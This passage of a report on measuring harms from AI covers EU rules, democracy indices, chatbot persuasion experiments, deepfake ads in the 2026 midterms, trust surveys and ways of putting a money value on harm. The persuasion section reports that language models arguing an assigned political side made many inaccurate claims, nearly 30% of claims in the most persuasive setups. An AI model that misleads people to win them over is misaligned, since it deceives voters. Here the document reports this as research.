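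The Omnibus's ban on AI "nudification", which took effect on 2 December 2026, is a better example. The ban covers systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general tools such as Grok if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The legislators first decided that such images were grave enough to prohibit, and made likelihood a secondary condition.

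Severity is not decisive everywhere in the Act. For instance, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues therefore read the Act as putting severity first, but also have regulators weigh the system's purpose and the costs of regulation.

### Choosing a convenient method

Companies assess many of these risks themselves. A provider whose system is on the Act's high-risk list can avoid that classification if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see that documentation, but the Omnibus reduced what the provider has to enter in the EU's database.

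Gasiola and colleagues warn that this could lead to "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method puts their system in a lower risk class. They don't document a company doing this, but the incentive is clear. A vendor with the London police's record of false alerts could make its errors sound negligible by reporting one per 300,000 faces instead of ten a year.

A company could also benefit from collecting very little data. If it runs 1,000 test searches and finds no false matches, it might report a risk of zero, although a true rate of 0.3% would produce no false matches in about 5% of such trials. Regulators could remove this advantage by requiring companies to report the upper end of the plausible range. A company that found no false matches in 1,000 tests would then report 0.3%, while one that found none in 100,000 could report 0.003%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring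 estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would also make it harder to hide an unfavourable estimate.

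## Measuring damage to democratic norms

When police arrest the wrong person, an assessor knows who suffered the harm. Damage to an election may instead fall on millions of voters who each lose very little, or on the election itself. A democratic norm is a rule of conduct, legal or informal, that lets citizens choose their leaders and hold them to account. Five norms cover most of what people fear AI will damage:

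| Norm | What an assessor could check | How AI might damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair elections | Could everyone entitled to vote do so, and did officials count correctly? | A cloned voice gives voters the wrong polling day |
| Informed choice | How many voters believed something false that affected their vote? | A deepfake shows a candidate saying something they never said |
| Free expression | Did critics or journalists keep quiet out of fear? | Automated surveillance picks out dissenters |
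| Accountable officials | Did proven misconduct cost a politician support? | A politician dismisses a real recording as fake |
| Accepted results | Did the losers concede? | Fabricated footage shows officials destroying ballots |

A country can do well on one norm and badly on another. Officials may count every vote correctly in an election where most voters were misinformed.

### How experts score a country

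The best-known scores come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), an institute at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts contribute ratings, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). V-Dem normally aims to have at least five experts answer each question about a country, often on a scale from 0 to 4.

Experts use such scales differently. If one gives a country 3 for press freedom and another gives it 2, they may disagree about the country, or the second may be stricter. To distinguish these cases, V-Dem also has experts rate imaginary countries, and some rate real countries outside their speciality. If the second expert also rates these countries a point lower, the two probably agree about the first country's press. A statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is, then produces a best estimate of the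 country's score with an uncertainty interval. The interval is wider when the experts are few or disagree.

V-Dem combines these estimates into indices. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1:

index = ¼E + ¼L + ½(E × L)

E is a rescaled electoral score that covers elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association. L covers limits on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. If E stays at 0.8 while L falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the index drops from about 0.79 to 0.59, even though elections are as good as before.

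The recent US decline looks similar. The country's score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. Nord and colleagues mainly blame the concentration of power in the presidency and pressure on the media and other critics. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year. V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote.

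V-Dem counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies worldwide at the end of 2025. But 21 countries were so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The trend also depends on whether countries are weighted by population. Democracy is back to its 1995 level for the average country, but to its 1978 level for the average person.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, rates 56% of 137 countries as autocracies, according to Particle.news' *Autocracies Now Outnumber Democracies, BTI 2026 Finds*. V-Dem's comparable figure is 51%. The foundation's index leaves out long-established Western democracies, which probably explains much of the gap.

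Some political scientists doubt the experts' ratings. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because of news coverage. If so, alarming stories about AI could lower a country's score even if AI had done no damage.

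### Why a national score cannot isolate AI

Even a perfectly accurate democracy score would not show how much of a change AI caused, because nobody knows what the score would have been without it. The US score fell by 0.18 in one year, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. V-Dem counts a country as declining on some aspect of democracy only if its score has fallen by at least 0.05 over ten years and the uncertainty intervals do not overlap. A drop of 0.01 caused by AI would be a fifth of the smallest decline that V-Dem counts.

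Economists often get around this problem by comparing places that adopted a technology with places that did not. That is difficult here because chatbots and image generators reached most countries within a few years of each other.

A country's democracy score may reveal little about a single event. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election after accusations of Russian interference. Romanians voted again in 2025, and the country's score rose slightly. The score can't show whether the interference changed many votes or whether AI played a part. It also doesn't measure the value of what was lost, which would depend on what citizens would give up to keep their democracy.

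### Experiments on persuasion

Random assignment provides the missing baseline, but only for a narrow question. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned side on one of 707 issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

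The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points. When they contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked much better, but it also made the model less accurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. With the most persuasive combinations, the average rose to 22.1 claims, of which 29.7%, or six to seven, were inaccurate. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause, since a model told to make things up was not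 significantly more persuasive.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports four experiments on national elections in the US, Canada and Poland and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. In the US, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

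These points measure how strongly a person supports a candidate, not percentages of the vote. If 100 means complete support for Harris, someone who moves from 10 to 14 still prefers Trump. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect could differ when a chatbot hides its purpose. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in their commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions.

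A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. This comparison helps set the baseline, because a campaign without chatbots would have used people. Few campaigns could have hired elite debaters to talk to every undecided voter, so the larger change may be that skilled persuasion is now cheap.

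### From an experiment to an election

To estimate the effect on an election, an assessor has to make assumptions that the experiments can't supply:

change in vote share = effect on votes × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts

If talking to a chatbot makes 3 in every 100 people switch to its candidate, the chatbot reaches 10% of voters, and half the effect lasts until election day, the candidate's vote share rises by 3 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.15 percentage points.

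That could decide a very close race. In the 2020 presidential election, about 5 million people voted in Georgia, and Joe Biden won the state by 11,779 votes, or 0.24 points. Under the same assumptions, a chatbot would talk to 500,000 Georgians and win over 15,000, of whom 7,500 would stay persuaded. Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the margin would change by 15,000.

| Assumptions | Change in vote share | Change in margin with 5 million voters |
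|---|---|---|
| 3-point effect, 10% reached, half lasts | 0.15 points | 15,000 votes |
| Only a third lasts | 0.10 points | 10,000 votes |
| Only 1% reached | 0.015 points | 1,500 votes |
| The other side reaches 8% with an equally good chatbot | 0.03 points | 3,000 votes |

Only the scenario in the first row would have changed the result in Georgia. The assumption about reach is probably the weakest. Half a million nine-minute conversations would take up 75,000 hours of voters' time, and most people don't want to spend nine minutes talking to a campaign's software. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck.

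When a campaign uses a chatbot to shift votes, the damage to informed choice depends on how many of those votes it won by deception, and on how much deception voters would have met anyway. The size of the shift doesn't measure that damage, even if it changes the winner. Campaigns exist to change minds, and a chatbot that openly wins votes with accurate arguments doesn't seem to break any democratic norm.

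### The liar's dividend

Realistic fakes could also help politicians escape the consequences of true stories by making it easier to call real evidence fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". It threatens the accountability of officials, one of the norms in the table.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake, using five experiments with more than 15,000 US adults. Participants read about or watched real scandals involving four politicians who were no longer active. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely claimed the story was fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

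For written stories, the two versions of the politician's false claim raised support by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw the false claim. Lying also gained more support than apologising or staying silent. For video, the false claim had a significant effect in only one of four tests. In a further experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain in support.

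The strongest of these results doesn't depend on AI, because politicians were calling written reports "fake news" long before chatbots. AI should add to the problem by making people doubt recordings, but the evidence for that effect is the weakest. However, the last video experiment took place in November 2022, when convincing AI video was still rare. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had already fallen to 8% by then, from 22% in February 2021. The reassuring result for video may therefore be out of date.

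### AI content in the 2026 midterms

The largest count of AI-made political advertising so far comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. That implies campaigns spent less than about $62,000 in 2024, a figure that is probably so low partly because few AI ads had been identified.

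The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track US political advertising, had found 33 AI ads in the campaign by May and 164 by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October the total was 220, with at least $137 million spent on them (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

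The researchers look for ads with AI disclaimers, follow news reports, and have their own staff watch for signs of AI. They call the result an undercount, because US federal law doesn't require campaigns to label AI. In September, 69% of the ads they had found carried no disclaimer. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI. His example of an obvious deepfake was a Maine ad showing a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

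Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). AI ads therefore made up less than 3% of the total.

None of these figures measures harm. Spending mostly reflects the price of airtime, so an expensive ad with a harmless AI background counts for more than a malicious deepfake that spreads for free. The number of ads doesn't reflect harm either, because a fake confession and a computer-generated sunset each count as one ad.

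It can be hard to judge how deceptive even a single ad is. In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an ad in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, read posts from X aloud. PolitiFact (2026) reported that Talarico had written the posts but had never recorded the readings. A viewer could learn what he wrote but be misled about how he said it.

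Researchers could measure the harm more directly by showing some voters the fake readings and others the same posts as plain text, then asking both groups what Talarico had said and done. The difference in the share of each group with false beliefs would be the part due to AI, since an ordinary attack ad could have used the text. Multiplying that difference by the number of viewers would give a rough count of people whom the AI footage misled. None of the published totals for the midterms is calculated this way. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' electoral and social impact was "yet to be seen".

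### Are fears about AI and elections exaggerated?

Many researchers think fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that the supply of misinformation already far exceeds demand, so making more has little effect. The people who consume most of it tend to be strong partisans who have already made up their minds. Voters are also hard to persuade through ordinary campaigning. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on US campaigns, and their best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on how people vote in general elections was zero. The chatbot experiments found larger effects, but their participants were paid and gave the chatbot their full attention.

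Others reply that experiments on voters measure the wrong kind of damage. Schiff and colleagues note that much remains unknown about the indirect effects of misinformation, especially over the medium to long term. This objection combines several arguments, some stronger than others.

Small effects can accumulate, but decay limits the total. Suppose a slanted chatbot shifts someone's views by 3 points every month, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The total levels off at 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5 points, which is worse than a single experiment would suggest.

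An experiment can't detect a change that affects everyone. If deepfakes have made the whole population more suspicious of video, the treatment and control groups are both more suspicious, and comparing them won't reveal the change. Surveys of trust repeated over many years might detect it, but they would have trouble identifying its cause.

The third argument is that a few powerful people can do serious damage even if voters hardly react. Schiff and colleagues describe how a claim that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup. An experiment on thousands of ordinary citizens would not have helped predict what a small group of soldiers would do. Romania's annulled election is similar because one court's decision mattered more than any measured change in opinion.

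The sceptics have the better evidence on mass persuasion in a single election, at least while both sides can use the same AI tools and few voters want to talk to them. Their evidence is much less informative about coups, courts and candidates who refuse to concede. But those who fear this kind of damage rely on a handful of striking cases, and they need to say what would count against their view. For example, an assessor could count how often politicians dismiss authentic recordings as AI-generated, and how often losing candidates cite fabricated evidence when they reject a result. V-Dem's experts already rate whether the losers accept an election, but their ratings don't record why losers refuse.

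## Measuring loss of trust in institutions

Repeated surveys of trust are the obvious way to check whether deepfakes are making whole populations more suspicious. But a fall in trust isn't necessarily a harm, because some institutions don't deserve the trust they have.

### When losing trust is a harm

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or institution that someone might trust. Both differ from reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner may be disappointed when it breaks but not betrayed. Someone with no other income may have to rely on a benefits office they don't trust.

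The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, rejects the aim of simply increasing trust. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust. Whether a change in trust is good or bad therefore depends on the institution:

| | Trust rises | Trust falls |
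|---|---|---|
| The institution is trustworthy | People use a service that deserves it | People avoid a service that would have helped them |
| The institution is untrustworthy | People expose themselves to mistreatment | People have learned something |

Bill Baine went months without unemployment benefits after facial identification software failed to recognise him. The harm was the missing money and the wasted months. If he now trusts the agency less, his new opinion is probably more accurate than his old one, so an assessor should not count the distrust itself as a further harm. But if the agency fixed its software and his distrust kept him from claiming again, he would lose money a second time, and the assessor should count that loss.

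AI could also do damage by raising trust. A fluent chatbot might make an incompetent agency seem competent, so fewer people check the agency's decisions. A survey would record this as an improvement. This is a problem for any scale that treats lost confidence in government as damage in itself, as Switzerland's does. To interpret a change in trust, an assessor also needs evidence of trustworthiness, such as how often the agency makes mistakes and whether it corrects them.

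### How the main surveys ask about trust

| Survey | Question about the national government | Possible answers | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Trust Survey | How much do you trust it? | 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), with 6 or more counting as trust | 40% (average of 33 countries, 2025) |
| Eurobarometer | Do you tend to trust it or tend not to trust it? | Two options | 36% (EU, spring 2025) |
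| World Values Survey | How much confidence do you have in it? | A great deal, quite a lot, not very much, none at all | Varies by country, with several years between rounds |

The first figure is from the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), and the second is from the European Commission's *Eurobarometer shows record high trust* (2025). They cover different countries, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of wording. But the OECD's results show how much the response scale can matter. In its survey, 40% trust their government, 43% don't, and 15% choose the midpoint. If those 15% had to pick a side, the share who trust their government could be anything from 40% to 55%.

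Averages can also give a different impression from percentages. If trust is measured from 0 to 10 and answers of 6 or more count as trusting the government, a country where everyone answers 5 has an average of 5 and nobody who counts as trusting. If half answer 0 and half answer 10, the average is still 5, but 50% count as trusting. The cut-off hides some large changes and exaggerates some small ones. A person who drops from 10 to 6 still counts as trusting, while one who drops from 6 to 5 does not.

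Results also depend on which institution a question names. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports that people tend to trust the police, courts and civil service significantly more than the national government. A question about the government may therefore miss damage that an AI system does to trust in a tax office. Even a question about one institution combines several judgements. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), from her Reith Lectures, O'Neill says she might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack.

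This matters less when the same survey repeats the same question. In the 18 countries with comparable data from all three OECD surveys, trust in government fell from 43.2% to 40.8% between 2021 and 2023, then recovered to 42.7% by 2025. Trust changed much more in some countries. In Greece, it fell from 32% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, according to the Greek news site ot.gr (2026). The US didn't take part, but the Partnership for Public Service asked Americans an identical question in 2026. Its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% trusted the federal government.

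Generative AI spread around the world between the OECD's first and last surveys, and average trust hardly changed. That is some evidence against a general collapse of trust, but AI could still have lowered trust while something else, such as falling inflation, raised it.

The 2025 survey also asked how confident people were that government use of AI would achieve six good outcomes. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) found that 35% weren't confident of any of them. While 43% expected better-tailored services, only 35% expected fair treatment and 32% expected the government to protect personal information. These answers are forecasts, and many respondents may never have dealt with a government AI system, so the answers don't measure how much trust people have already lost because of such systems.

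### What a survey of 2,000 people can detect

A survey of a random sample has a margin of error of about:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who trust the government and n is the number of respondents. About 95% of samples would give a result within this margin of the true figure. With 40% trusting and 2,000 respondents, the margin is 2.1 percentage points. The margin for a change between two such surveys is √2 times as large, or 3.0 points, because both results are uncertain.

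This is a realistic sample size. New Zealand's part of the 2025 OECD survey had 2,004 respondents, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions* (2026). The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) is based on 26,415 interviews across the EU, but averages fewer than 1,000 per country, so the margin of error for a change in a typical country is over 4 points.

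Most effects of a single AI system would be much smaller than these margins, unlike Greece's 8-point fall. Suppose a faulty benefits system wrongs 2% of adults, and the 40% of them who trusted the government stop trusting it. The national figure would fall by only 0.8 points. Two surveys of 2,000 people each would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting a fall of that size. For an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point fall, each survey would need about 38,000 respondents.

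The true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives, because in most countries the OECD fills quotas to make respondents resemble the population instead of drawing a random sample. People who join online panels may differ from everyone else in ways the quotas don't cover, including how trusting they are.

### Experiments on AI, news and government

Experiments can detect smaller effects because researchers control who is exposed to AI. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) describe the largest recent one in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. They worked with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, and in early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes. Readers who took the first had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, and got only 28% of the answers right. Readers who took the control quiz had to say where real photographs had been taken.

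The AI quiz increased concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, but it reduced trust in news outlets and social media platforms by only 0.05. Trust in the newspaper itself fell by about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 3. If answers to a national survey followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would lower a 40% trust figure to about 38%, a drop that two surveys of 2,000 people would usually fail to detect. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the survey with 1,683 different people and found no effect on concern about misinformation. By then, readers may have already known most of what the quiz showed them.

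Labelling an article as AI-written seems to make people doubt that article without making them more worried about misinformation in general. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a note saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but had no significant effect on general concern about online misinformation. The level of detail in the label may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which had only 40 participants, a detailed notice about AI use reduced trust in news stories but a one-line notice did not.

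These results concern what readers are told about authorship, which may affect their trust more than whether a human or an AI actually wrote the text. Song, Suau and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,600 people in Spain and the UK to rate false news stories, and found no significant difference in trust between stories written by humans and those written by ChatGPT (*Trust in Disinformation Narratives*).

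For automated public decisions, the effect depends heavily on how the researchers describe the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) had 1,201 people in the UK read short scenarios about tax, welfare and bail. Some described human officials doing the work. The others described AI doing it and listed the benefits, and most of these added a warning that the government would become dependent on AI, that people couldn't properly contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

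Describing only the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. All three warnings reduced trust below its level in the human scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' feeling that they were losing control over government decisions averaged 4.14 with human officials, about 0.4 points more with beneficial AI, and around 5.4 with any of the warnings.

Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the successful adoption of AI in government could lead to its failure, because wider use makes people more aware of its drawbacks. That is plausible, but none of the scenarios warned about the faults of human officials, who can also be inscrutable and hard to challenge, so some of the fall in trust may come from reading any criticism of government. The experiment also measured reactions to a few paragraphs, and people who have received a faster tax refund or a wrongful refusal might react differently.

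The best-known early experiment on deepfakes had a similarly indirect result. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw one of two short clips, and others saw the full video, which reveals that it is fake. The clips didn't deceive more people than the full video, but they left more people unsure whether Obama had said it (35–37%, versus 27.5%). People who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

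Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes reduce trust by creating uncertainty. They estimated this indirect effect at 0.015 points on a four-point scale. Because they randomly assigned which video people saw, but not whether people felt uncertain, something else about the people who felt unsure could explain their lower trust. Overall, trust differed by about 0.01 points between people who saw a clip and people who saw the full video, which is indistinguishable from zero.

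### Comparing answers with behaviour

O'Neill doubts that survey answers reveal much about trust. People say they distrust the police but call them when in trouble, or distrust hospital consultants but complain when an operation is delayed. She thinks behaviour is better evidence where people have alternatives. For example, someone who really distrusts tap water can boil it or buy bottled water. Where people have no alternative, their behaviour reveals little about trust.

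The German experiment supports her doubts. Readers who took the AI quiz reported slightly less trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung, but in the next three days they visited its site 2.5% more than the control group. After five months, they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to still be subscribers. Campante and colleagues explain that a reliable newspaper becomes more valuable when everything else online becomes less reliable, even if readers trust it a little less. From the survey alone, the quiz would have seemed to damage the newspaper. But nearly all of these readers already subscribed to a respected newspaper, so the result may not apply to less reliable outlets, or to a government agency with no competitors.

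For public institutions, an assessor could look at whether people claim benefits, obey rules and report crimes. Some researchers go further and link lost trust to death rates. But all of these behaviours can change for reasons unrelated to trust:

| Behaviour | Why distrust might reduce it | What else might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming benefits | People fear a false accusation of fraud | Harder forms, or fewer people in need |
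| Paying taxes | People think officials treat them unfairly | Lower incomes, or weaker enforcement |
| Reporting crimes | Victims expect the police to ignore or mistreat them | Less crime |

The number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40% after the US adopted ID.me, but only part of that fall could be evidence of lost trust. Besides fraudsters and people like Baine, it could include people who no longer trusted the agency enough to apply. An assessor could estimate the size of this last group by surveying eligible people who didn't claim about their reasons.

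### Linking a fall in trust to one system

The usual method, which economists call difference-in-differences, is to compare people affected by a system with similar people who were not, both before and after it arrived. For example, researchers could compare how trust changed in a city that introduced a faulty benefits system with how it changed in a similar city that did not.

| Claimants who trust the benefits office | Before | After | Change |
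|---|---|---|---|
| City with the new system | 50% | 38% | −12 points |
| City without it | 48% | 45% | −3 points |

Trust also fell by 3 points in the city without the system, so the system's estimated effect is a fall of 9 points, not 12. This assumes that trust would have fallen equally in both cities without the system. Figures from earlier years can make that assumption more or less believable, but can't prove it. Sampling error is also larger because the estimate combines four survey results. With 500 people in each survey, the margin of error is almost 9 points, so even this large effect would only just be detectable. Interviewing the same people both times would usually reduce the margin.

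Campante and colleagues applied this method to visits to the newspaper's site, with the advantage that participants were randomly assigned to a quiz. After adjusting for the date, they found that daily visits rose after the quiz by 0.19 in the control group and 0.30 in the AI group, a difference of 0.11. Comparing the AI group only with its own past would have put the effect at 0.30, almost three times as large.

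A real scandal is harder to study. News of it reaches people the system never affected, so the comparison group loses trust too and the method underestimates the total damage. People who lose their benefits may also drop out of a survey of claimants, leaving those the system treated well. And the method can't easily separate the effect of the system from that of the publicity, which may come years later.

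If the system gives people risk scores and investigates everyone above 70, an assessor could compare trust among those who scored just above 70 and those who scored just below. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the investigation, and both see the same news. Any difference in trust would therefore show the effect of being investigated, but only for people close to the cut-off.

A dispute about Milwaukee shows that such estimates can be fragile even with plentiful data on behaviour. In 2005 a newspaper revealed that off-duty police officers had beaten a Black man named Frank Jude. Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk (2016) compared emergency calls before and after the story, and estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls over the following year, with more than half of the loss in Black neighbourhoods. Michael Zoorob (2020) found that the effect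 was no longer statistically significant without a single unusual week at the end of the data. Desmond and colleagues stood by their conclusion. Even if they are correct, the residents who stopped calling may have been right to distrust the police. The harm would then be the crimes that went unreported and the conduct that made people afraid to call.

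## Converting non-fatal harm into money or years of good life

Leaked records, wrongful refusals and lost trust are measured in different units, so comparing them with each other or with deaths requires converting them to a common unit. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) describes a hospital buyer choosing between two AI systems that screen diabetic patients for eye disease. The systems make different mistakes, so the buyer has to decide whether a false alarm, which leads to unnecessary treatment, is worse than a missed case. Such comparisons are relatively easy in medicine because people broadly agree that its purpose is longer and healthier lives. Software that removes hate speech from Facebook is a harder case, because it might prevent suicides but also silence legitimate speech.

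### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented:

VSL = amount each person will pay ÷ reduction in each person's risk

If 100,000 people would each pay $141 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.1 million to prevent one expected death. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million as the US health department's central figure, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million, and Switzerland has its own price per fatality for national risk analysis.

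None of these figures is the price of a particular person's life. Someone who would pay $141 to avoid a tiny risk of death would not agree to die for $14.1 million. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to judging spending proposals, makes the same distinction and tells officials not to use its equivalent figure in rescues or emergencies.

The VSL leaves out every harm that doesn't kill. It also depends on income, since richer people can pay more for safety. Kearsley assumes that it rises in proportion to earnings, so a population that earns twice as much would have a VSL twice as high. The US health department uses a population average, which avoids valuing a rich American above a poor one, but that choice is a policy decision. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, according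 to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The CPSC (2026) has since withdrawn it, saying that the evidence was weak and that the guidance made it look as if the agency was inflating benefits to justify regulation.

### QALYs and DALYs

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines the length of a life with its quality:

QALYs = years lived × quality of life

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by their quality, which is 1 in full health and 0 in a state as bad as death, so ten years at 0.8 make 8 QALYs. A widely used questionnaire for measuring quality covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Under this measure, a loss of privacy or dignity counts only if it affects one of those, most likely by making someone anxious.

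To price a QALY, Kearsley divides the VSL by the number of QALYs a typical 40-year-old has left. That number is 33.6, or 19.5 after discounting future years by 3% a year. The discounted number gives $726,000 per QALY, and a 7% discount rate raises this to $1,205,000. The British figures are much lower. *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) uses the UK health department's value of £70,000 for a year in full health, in 2022 prices. NICE, which decides whether new medicines are worth buying for the National Health Service, now uses a threshold of £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. That threshold is lower partly because it guides spending from a limited health budget, while the £70,000 is an estimate of what people think a healthy year is worth.

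The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) counts health lost rather than health enjoyed:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (people ill × disability weight × years ill)

The weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. They come largely from surveys in which people read descriptions of two people and choose the healthier one. In the 2019 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, the weight was 0.030 for mild anxiety and 0.133 for moderate anxiety. Governments have no standard price for a DALY. Researchers often used one to three times a country's income per person, but staff at the World Health Organization have warned against relying on that rule. Like QALYs, DALYs do not count a loss of rights or privacy that leaves a person healthy.

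### WELLBYs

A WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, lasting a year:

WELLBYs = people × change in life satisfaction × years

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a 0–10 scale, at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she would update this guidance, and she pointed to the 2021 version (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

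The lower figure comes from the value of a QALY, which is £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their life satisfaction at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life as bad as death would rate 1. One QALY is then worth seven points, and dividing £70,158 by seven gives £10,023. In a small British survey, the rating for a life as bad as death was nearer 2, which would raise the result to about £11,700.

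The higher figure comes from the relationship between life satisfaction and income. Satisfaction rises by about 1.96 points each time income is multiplied by about 2.7, which is a one-unit rise in its natural logarithm. At average earnings of £30,673, small gains in satisfaction are therefore worth £30,673 ÷ 1.96, or £15,649, per point. The official £13,000 is the midpoint of the two rounded results. Seven WELLBYs are supposed to equal one QALY, but at £13,000 each they come to £91,000, about 30% more than the QALY price.

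WELLBYs can capture harms that health measures miss. HM Treasury cites an estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, and values that loss at £5,980 a year on top of lost pay. In the earlier hiring example, unequal treatment kept 72 people out of work for an extra six months each. Their lost life satisfaction would be valued at about £215,000, in addition to their lost wages.

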